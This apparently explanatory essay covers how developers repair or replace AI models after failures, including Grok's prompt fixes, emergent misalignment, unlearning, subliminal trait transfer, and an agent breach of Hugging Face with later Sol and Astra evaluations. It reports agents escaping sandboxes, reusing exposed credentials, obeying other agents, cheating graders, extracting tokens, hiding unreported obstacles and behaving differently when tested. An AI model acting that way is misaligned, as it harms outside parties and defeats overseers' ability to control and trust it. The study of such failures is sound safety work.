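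Outside testing also suggested that the fault lay in the model. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain the behaviour. But Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the result provides little evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour.

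OpenAI was quicker to give a fuller account of the flattery. It first blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", an explanation Willison criticised as "relatively thin". Two days after that criticism, the company published its fuller account, in which it admitted that it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts. Both companies' first explanations were good enough for containment but a poor basis for choosing a permanent remedy.

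Self-interest can also lead a company to blame a deeper cause than the evidence supports. A developer with a successor ready to sell gains from blaming the old model's weights, because switching to the new model then seems to be the only fix. Regulators can guard against both biases by asking for the re-runs behind a diagnosis. If the pharmacy blames a missing sentence in CareLine's prompt, it should be able to show how often Model A approves the ibuprofen with and without the sentence, and what happens when the customer asks about aspirin instead.

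## Repairing the model in service

A developer that has found the fault can often repair it while people keep using the product. It can edit the system prompt, add a filter or limit, train the model further on corrected examples, or try to remove knowledge from the weights. Only the last two change the model itself.

| Repair | Where it applies | Time to ship | What stays in the weights | Known side effects |
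|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Products that use that prompt | Hours | The whole fault | New lines can clash with other instructions |
| Filter or limit | The routes it guards | Hours to weeks | The whole fault | Harmless requests fail |
| Further training | Every product that runs the new weights | Days to weeks, plus testing | Sometimes a remnant that standard tests miss | Unrelated behaviour can change |
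| Removing knowledge | Every product that runs the new weights | Days to weeks, plus testing | Often much of the knowledge, in suppressed form | Related knowledge can suffer, and later training can undo the removal |

### Editing the system prompt

A model processes the system prompt together with the user's message every time it answers. Adding a line to the prompt changes how likely each possible answer is, but it can't rule one out, because everything else in the conversation also has an effect. The extra sentence in CareLine's prompt therefore made the warfarin mistake much rarer but didn't eliminate it.

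Elon Musk's company xAI repaired its Grok chatbot in service several times in 2025. Grok replies to posts on the social network X, so its failures are immediately public. In February, new lines in its prompt stopped it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee and removed the lines, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). But Grok's answers to the same questions remained softer than before the lines were added. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training, which would not appear in the prompt.

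On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. The next day it cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and restored the previous version. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects, so the restored prompt seems to have worked.

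xAI also promised to publish its prompts, to stop individual employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These promises mattered more than the restored prompt, since the company had now blamed the same kind of lapse twice in about three months. In July lawmakers were still asking which of the promised checks xAI had put in place, as the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, shows.

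Grok failed again on 8 July 2025, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. Engineers tested parts of the instructions separately and blamed a few lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. In threads that contained extremist posts, Grok copied the extremism. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, although the company had noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July.

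xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It may not have been the only recent change that mattered. Fortune (2025) had reported on 8 July that new instructions told Grok to assume that some media information was biased, and xAI's list of culprits did not include them.

xAI blamed the instructions given to the model, but Musk, the company's owner, blamed the model's weights. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

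Both may have been partly right. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a system prompt made from two of the lines that xAI had blamed. The ordinary model did not misbehave, but a version that the researchers had trained on insecure computer code gave harmful answers especially often under the same prompt. Whether the lines were safe therefore depended on the model's weights. But GPT-4.1 isn't Grok, and the test questions contained no extremist threads to copy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the July failure came from Grok's weights.

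xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, within days of the incident. Anyone who compared Grok's answers before and after might have been seeing the effect of the deleted lines, the new prompt or the new weights. Grok 4 also had faults of its own. When users asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it often searched for Musk's posts. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", so the old model's failure had reached its successor through the news about it.

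xAI patched these faults with the prompt as well. Willison (2025) published the new lines, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok", and not to trust outside sources about its identity. xAI soon added "even when asked" to the line about identity, presumably because the first wording had left a gap. The prompt also noted that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). That was a frank admission that the edit was a stopgap.

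A fix to one model's prompt doesn't automatically carry over to its successor. The same article reports that xAI removed permission to make "politically incorrect" statements from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but Grok 4's prompt still allowed them if they were well supported.

Nearly all the repairs xAI described in these months were to instructions, code or staff procedures. xAI changed models only once, to Grok 4, whose training must have begun well before the July failure.

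### Adding a filter or limit

An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The output filter can therefore catch a bad reply to an innocent question. When a filter flags a problem, the system can refuse, show a warning or pass the request to another model. A company can also limit use, as Microsoft did when it capped the length of Bing Chat conversations in 2023.

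When dangerous requests are rare, a filter can block more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose CareLine receives 10,000 questions a day, and 50 of them concern dangerous combinations of medicines. A new filter catches 48 of the 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which is 199 questions. About four in five of the questions it flags are therefore harmless. If the pharmacy loosens the filter to reduce these errors, the filter will miss more of the dangerous questions.

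The abuse of Grok's image tools shows how much depends on where a company puts its filters. xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). People used the tools to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million Grok images and classified 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

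The group found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated that there were more than 23,000 in all, according to a news article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum, but the figure is extrapolated from the sample. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexual. Even a much lower total would be a very serious failure.

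The explanation changed over time. In early January a post from the Grok account admitted "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). By 14 January Musk was stressing that Grok makes images only when users ask, and attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking", NewsX reported. In November the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blamed "bad actors" and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. Virginia's attorney general argues in the lawsuit that the weak safeguards were a design choice, "not a failure but a feature", and cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent".

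xAI's first response was a limit. It stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images, which Virginia says simply made the abuse profitable. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. This block covered paying subscribers too, and DW reported that X also added restrictions by location.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer sexualised images than before, but the chatbot still met 45 of 55 requests for them. In many of these requests, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. About two weeks later, the chatbot met 29 of 43 requests. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with batches this small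 the difference could be chance, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything in between.

The failure continued on routes that the repair had not covered. In November Virginia made the same complaint, alleging that X's January statements had been misleading because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) had reported in June that sexualised images were still on the platform. Some of those may have been old images, which a filter on new requests doesn't delete.

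The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that effective safeguards are difficult to build even for a company acting in good faith, because users find creative ways around them. That difficulty doesn't explain why Grok did so much worse than ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama on plain requests. The Reuters reporters weren't using sophisticated tricks, and the other three models declined all the identical or near-identical requests they received.

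A chatbot's promise to stop does not repair the model, because a reply in a conversation does not change its weights or filters. Ashley St. Clair, a plaintiff in a case over images that Grok generated, said that Grok confirmed she did not consent and promised to stop, but then produced more images, which were more explicit.

### Training on corrected examples

For a deeper repair, engineers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on good answers to the kinds of question it got wrong. But the same weights produce all the model's answers, so training on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on others.

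In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness and no warning about it. The training also changed the model's behavior in conversations that had nothing to do with code, where it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues report that 20% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious in ways that its developer did not intend. The figure rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

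*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on secure code did not develop the broad misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The misbehaviour seems to have depended on the model learning to give people harmful code they had not asked for, since insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause it.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, as they report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They think that base training leaves a model able to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. They found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made ordinary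 GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it in the damaged models made them misbehave less. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four openly available models and could bring misbehaviour close to its normal rate by adjusting them.

*Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence in favour of repair. OpenAI took the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 30 steps and 120 examples, its measured misalignment was 0%. Because so little training restored the original good behaviour, that behaviour was probably still in the weights.

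Retraining on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, also reduced misalignment to 0.5%. But the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. If the pharmacy retrains Model A, it should therefore use questions about combining medicines, not just examples of careful, polite service. Wang and colleagues also found that some misbehaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and they warn that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

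Dubiński and colleagues searched more thoroughly for misalignment that remains after such a repair. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o scored 0% under the same prompt.

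The 0.41% rate is small, and the researchers saw it only when they recreated a feature of the bad training data. Mixing good and bad examples in one round of training hid far more misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of those under the code prompt. In another test, one fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

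These experiments were small and artificial. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting, where models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks then misbehaved more widely. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. This result is more worrying than the 0.41%, because a developer could easily retrain a model on conversations and then sell it as an agent.

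MacDiarmid's team had more success with prevention. In "inoculation prompting", the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case, so the model is less likely to learn a generally bad character from it. This cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. The instruction has to be present while the model is learning the bad behaviour, so the method is more useful for a new training run than for patching a finished model. Dubiński and colleagues found that, after this training, prompts resembling the instruction, and sometimes prompts with the opposite meaning, could bring the misbehaviour back.

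*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested another form of prevention by training a model on documents that described cheating on tasks as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarding it for cheating. When asked about itself, the model endorsed the view in the documents, but it still misbehaved broadly. A developer therefore can't use a model's statements about its own values to show that training has worked.

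### Removing knowledge from the weights

Sometimes the problem is something the model has learned, such as private data, copyrighted text or how to make a weapon. Researchers call removing such material unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the aim as removing the influence of chosen data while keeping the model's performance on everything else. Most methods use more training. One common method reverses the usual training adjustment, so that the model becomes less likely to produce a given text instead of more likely.

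Removing material from a model often appears to work at first, but further training can undo it. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy on the removed material to below 40% (guessing would give 35%). The researchers then retrained the models on similar but different material. Most scored above 45% after one pass and about 50% after five. Models treated with the researchers' own method stayed below 40%, although five passes is a fairly short test.

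A rising score after retraining might only mean that the model has learned the material again. To rule this out, researchers can remove a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them and ask about the rest. Any of the remaining facts that the model recovers must have survived in its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes this design and cites earlier tests in which models recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods suppress knowledge more than they erase it.

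Removed knowledge can also return by accident when the model is trained on harmless, unrelated tasks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points to the sentence structure of the new training material as a hidden cause. Routine updates could therefore restore the knowledge, so the developer needs to check for it after each one.

Further training can restore knowledge that was removed from a model, and how serious this is depends on who controls the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the removal methods it tested withstood further training. A small model regained nearly all of its performance on a test of hazardous biology within 200 steps. But the researchers could save the change that had removed the knowledge and reapply it with little compute, which lowered the score even in models retrained directly on the removed material. A company that keeps its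 weights private can do this after every update, but it can't make others do so once it has published the weights.

Unlearning would be the wrong repair for CareLine. The warfarin answer came from missing knowledge or a tendency to reassure users, and removing information about ibuprofen from the model would not make it safer.

### When a patch is enough

Repair looks most promising when the fault is recent and the developer knows what caused it. The 120-example reversal had both advantages, because the researchers had created the fault in a short training run on a model that had behaved well. A company that discovers a fault after months of mixed training may not know which examples to correct or which cues to include in its tests.

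Measurements inside the model may reveal faults that tests miss. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues found that the pattern they associate with malicious characters was already more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on their tests. But they knew roughly what to look for, and it is less clear that the method would reveal an unfamiliar fault.

Suppose the pharmacy learns that Model A picked up its reassuring tone from old chats about refills. It retrains the model on 500 corrected answers about combining medicines, and CareLine now approves the ibuprofen in none of 100 re-runs. But when a tester asks the same question halfway through a refill order, CareLine approves it in 12 of 100 runs. The retraining has helped a great deal, but it has also hidden part of the fault, which the pharmacy would have missed if it had tested only the conversation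 that became public. The pharmacy should keep the new weights, since they are better than the old ones, and leave its drug interaction filter on.

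## Putting a successor in its place

When retraining leaves part of a fault in a model's weights, a replacement model may have the same fault. The pharmacy could move CareLine from Model A to Model B, which has never told anyone on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine. But the company that trained Model A would also be training Model B, and it would probably reuse much of what went into Model A.

### What carries over

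A successor inherits most directly from its predecessor when the two share a base model. A developer may build several models on one base and change only the later training. If Model A learned too little about drug interactions in base training, a Model B built on the same base starts with the same gap, which later training may or may not fill.

A successor built on a new base model can still inherit a fault through its training data. Training Model B on the refill chats that gave Model A its reassuring tone would push it towards the same tone. Developers also use older models to write training material for newer ones, so a successor may learn partly by imitating the model it replaces.

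The reward design and the graders (the programs, people or models that score answers during training) may also stay the same. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original library, copied the library and received a high reward. Any successor trained on the same task with the same grader has the same incentive to break in.

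Replacing a model also leaves the same staff and deadlines in place. A new model would not have changed OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

A successor need not inherit everything from the old model, because a company can correct a grader or discard bad data while keeping the same base model. A regulator who hears that Model B has replaced Model A should ask which of these parts are new.

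### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a much less visible kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on these numbers, which never mentioned owls, the student came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version with cats, in which some students also picked up the teacher's manner and wrote things like "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

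Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues explain in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

The 2025 paper offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose two models start with identical weights, and a developer makes a small adjustment to one so that it favours owls. The adjustment slightly changes everything that model writes, including its numbers. If the developer then trains the second model to match those numbers, its weights tend to move in a similar direction because both models started with the same weights. A model with different weights would need different changes to match the numbers, and those changes need not have anything to do with owls.

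Later work has weakened the condition without removing it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials with small models. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any comparison student had, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their base training data in a different order, only 19% of students did so, and the typical gain was 0.8 points, though one student gained 61. A different base therefore makes this kind of inheritance much weaker in most cases, but doesn't reliably prevent it.

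Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the training text and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next word. The student picked up the teacher's preference this way too. A developer who searched the text for signs of that preference would be checking the wrong thing, because the teacher wrote none of it.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on cheating in much the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. They altered a teacher so that it always tried to hack a chess game it could not win fairly, then trained students on number sequences it had produced. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with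 men's names. A successor could apparently inherit a habit that appears only in certain circumstances, and an ordinary test might easily miss it.

The researchers planted these traits deliberately and made them strong. The chess students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the text it produces. None of the experiments studied a commercial model and its replacement, so they show that a fault could pass to a successor this way, but not how often that happens.

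If the pharmacy trained Model B on 50,000 practice conversations about refills written by Model A, and both models were built on the same base, Model B could pick up some of Model A's tendencies even if the pharmacy deleted every mention of medicines. Buying a base model from another supplier would reduce that risk, but Model B could still learn from conversations that openly show Model A reassuring people when it shouldn't.

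### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's releases in the second half of 2026 are a test of how much of its predecessor a successor leaves behind. They followed a serious failure during internal testing, outside any product.

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards in the customer versions because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

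The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have no known solution. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and looked for the answers there. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 10 and 13 July they found login credentials that other people had exposed online, broke into the company's systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used unsanctioned channels that week, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

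Much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Most of the agents had already used a shortcut to get the right answer, but they had read the public description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

The agents also took instructions from one another. One paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Others looked at the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left.

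People had missed chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced that alert to the evaluation and decided not to stop it. Replacing the models would not fix this part of the failure, so OpenAI also had to change its rules on who must respond to a warning and who can halt a run.

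### Which model had failed

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and named one product, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, but an internal research model did most of the damage. That model was about the same size as Sol. OpenAI had no plan to release it and had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

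OpenAI stopped all use of that model and, by 25 July, all training and use of models derived from it. The company had reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload involving the model family, but on 29 July it found another version still running and stopped that too.

The next product, GPT-6 Astra, was already in development. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that no model it planned to release soon had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. However, according to its technical report, in a separate test on 19 July, agents from another unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. That model belonged to the same family as Astra.

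OpenAI argues that the two were distinct models with different post-training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". This is a fair point, but it also suggests that the models share their base training, which would make it easier for one to inherit the other's fault. The connection doesn't prove that Astra had the same fault, but it was a good reason to look for it.

The technical report traces the fault mainly to rewards. During training runs that led to the research model, agents cheated in increasingly serious ways, and some received high scores for it. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work together inadvertently taught them to look for partners where they weren't supposed to have any.

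After the incident, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to secure its systems and strengthen its alignment training. It made more use of graders that score how a model did a task as well as whether it finished, and that reward it for stopping when a task is impossible. It also began building training exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. Many of its alignment methods had been in development well before July, so Astra was only partly a response to the failure. The company also planned to filter AI-written training data more strictly and to test the alignment of unreleased models that it uses as teachers. Given the subliminal learning results, testing the teachers seems more promising than filtering the data.

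### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra compared

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, called it "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the evidence, including results from two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
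| Attacking an off-limits service during hard ExploitGym tasks | 55.4% | 0% | No attacks seen |
| Obeying unauthorised messages from other agents | 52% | 0% | No cases seen |
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | No attempts seen |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | 3.4 times lower |
| Unintended outcomes in workplace software, without added instructions | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 times lower |
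| The same, with the instructions that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 times lower |
| Higher-severity flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | 53% fewer |
| Falsifying data labels in Apollo's simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% | About 200 times lower |

For the first test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Breaking in was about as much work as one of the easier tasks. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. Astra's attack rate stayed at zero elsewhere, while Sol's was 56% in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and 59.6% in a rerun that OpenAI added to the card on 22 September, using a slightly updated test.

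Training Astra for the test could have produced its score of zero. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to explain how the test and the training were related. It said it had designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, but had not built training exercises to target the test or reproduce the incident. Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test was meant to measure whether the effect of that training carried over. OpenAI also warned that a score of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

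This correction is useful but leaves a small gap. OpenAI states that Astra had finished training before it built the tests on reviewers' refusals and on warnings. For the ExploitGym test, it states only that the work took place after the incident, and some of Astra's training also took place after the incident. OpenAI may therefore have known Astra's scores on ExploitGym while it could still adjust the training, even if it never trained Astra on the test.

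In the second test, OpenAI gave the models a browsing task and a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. It then repeatedly revised the set-up to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of how often Sol obeyed strangers in ordinary use. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of cases but never followed the improper instructions.

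GPT-6 Sol, which took over Sol's name and was added to the card on 22 September, did less well than Astra. It followed the instructions in 11% of the cases where it found the board. A customer who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol could easily have read about Astra's perfect score and assumed it applied to the new Sol.

The two- to threefold improvement often cited for the workplace test applies only with the default instructions, which tell the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. These instructions cut Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0% without any change to its weights. With them, Astra's rate was 3.0%, and the difference between 8.0% and 3.0% shows how much safer the product became. The 5.5-fold fall without the instructions is a better measure of how much the model itself improved. Even with the instructions, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of the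 relevant cases, compared with 8.8% for Sol.

The coding comparison comes closest to everyday work, at least inside OpenAI. The company took past conversations in which its staff had given a model tasks, left them unchanged, and had both models produce the next turn with simulated tools. An automatic monitor then checked for behaviour to which a reasonable user would strongly object. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The fall from 73 to 34 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so part of the fall could be because the monitor missed more of Astra's objectionable behaviour.

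### A general improvement or a narrow one

Critics noted that Astra's record is perfect on the tests that most resemble the Hugging Face incident, while the serious flags in ordinary coding work only halved. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the incident, told readers not to be encouraged by the zeros. Transformer, which covers AI, quoted Greenblatt as saying they looked like "whack-a-mole", or "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives".

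Penalties for cheating can teach a model either to stop cheating or to avoid only the kinds of cheating that its graders catch. In both cases the model would show no cheating on a test that resembles its training, but its behaviour would differ where a grader is unlikely to notice, which is where it matters most.

Two results complicate the critics' account, though, because narrow training against the July incident would not easily explain them. One of the largest falls in the table is in Apollo's test, where the model had to label data for research on the welfare of AI systems, a task that has little to do with breaking into servers. Sol also failed ten times as often as Astra to admit that a search tool was broken.

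False alarms may also explain the smaller fall in coding work. An automatic monitor raises some about any model, and serious flags were already rare. If 15 of the flags in each group were false, the real number would have fallen threefold, from 58 to 19. False alarms are a less likely explanation for the less serious flags, because those flags were much more common and fell only from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

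The most worrying evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which built a simulation of recent incidents without using OpenAI's tests. The institute gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

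This test resembles the July incident at least as closely as OpenAI's own test does, and Astra failed it 12% of the time. Training had apparently taught Astra not to attack a forbidden service beside its task, but hadn't reliably taught it to stay within the task's scope. The institute gave no figure for Sol, so the result doesn't show whether Astra was an improvement. Astra also often remarked that the environment might be simulated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

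One coding result also supports the critics. Serious flags fell overall, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. The agents in July had used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face, so if OpenAI had fixed every behavior close to the incident, these flags should have fallen first.

The evidence supports OpenAI's narrower claim reasonably well. Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a wide range of tests, including some that OpenAI built after training and one that outsiders ran. Apollo cautioned that Astra's low rates were weak evidence, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Transformer reported a launch claim that Astra was the most "aligned model" in the world. That claim goes well beyond this evidence, since the card compares Astra's alignment only with that of OpenAI's own models.

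### What the safeguards would have done

OpenAI also argues that the July incident gives a misleading picture of its products. In *Path to Astra*, the company says it believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident. If so, people who used Sol in ChatGPT were never exposed to anything like the 55.4% rate, and the most urgent repair was to better protect the internal tests.

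The company supports this with experiments it ran afterwards. Its models' tendency to attack forbidden infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each of the July sessions OpenAI tested. The company calls some of these experiments preliminary.

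If 55.4% of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack, about seven would still do so even after a hundredfold reduction, and in July a single agent's discovery soon reached the others through the message board. The reviewing model might well have stopped those seven, but it would have had to block them rather than just raise an alarm, because people received an alarm on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

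OpenAI also estimates that a monitor that reads agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the estimate is for the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, which it had improved using what it learned from the incident. The estimate is therefore better evidence about whether OpenAI would catch a similar incident in the future than about whether it would have caught this one in July.

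If safeguards could have prevented the incident with the old models, an incident-free autumn with Astra would not show that the new weights were safer, because Astra went on sale with stronger safeguards than Sol had in July. The tests without safeguards are a better guide to how safe the weights are.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, so it never failed in public use. It therefore isn't an example of a distrusted model that a company replaces after an incident. GPT-6 Astra stayed in service in the meantime.

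Withholding a model protects customers only from direct exposure to its faults. Some of those faults may still reach customers if the company builds its next release on the withheld weights or uses the withheld model to write or score training material. OpenAI never offered the July research model for sale either, and it still had to track down the model's derivatives.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, along with a new Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to tell the user about an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. GPT-6 Astra had made one of its clearest gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar problem, the broken search tool, so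 one version's gains did not all carry over to the next.

An unreported obstacle can be worse than an open failure for someone relying on the work. If CareLine answered the ibuprofen question without mentioning that it could not open the customer's prescription record, the customer would assume that it had checked for warfarin.

OpenAI dealt with the omissions partly by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says these instructions substantially reduce the omissions. So the new model needed a fix from the day it went on sale, and customers who run it in their own software don't get the added instructions.

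## Testing whether the fix is real

The same tests work for a patch and for a successor, because they compare how the old and new versions behave, regardless of how the developer made the new one. The pharmacy could use them on a retrained Model A or on Model B. The procedure has six steps, and each rules out a different way a fix could appear to work when it doesn't.

| Step | At the pharmacy | What a good result rules out |
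|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the original failure | Re-run the warfarin conversation many times on the old version | The test can't trigger the fault at all |
| Write held-out variants | Ask about aspirin, misspell ibuprofen, ask halfway through a refill order | The fix covers only the conversation that became public |
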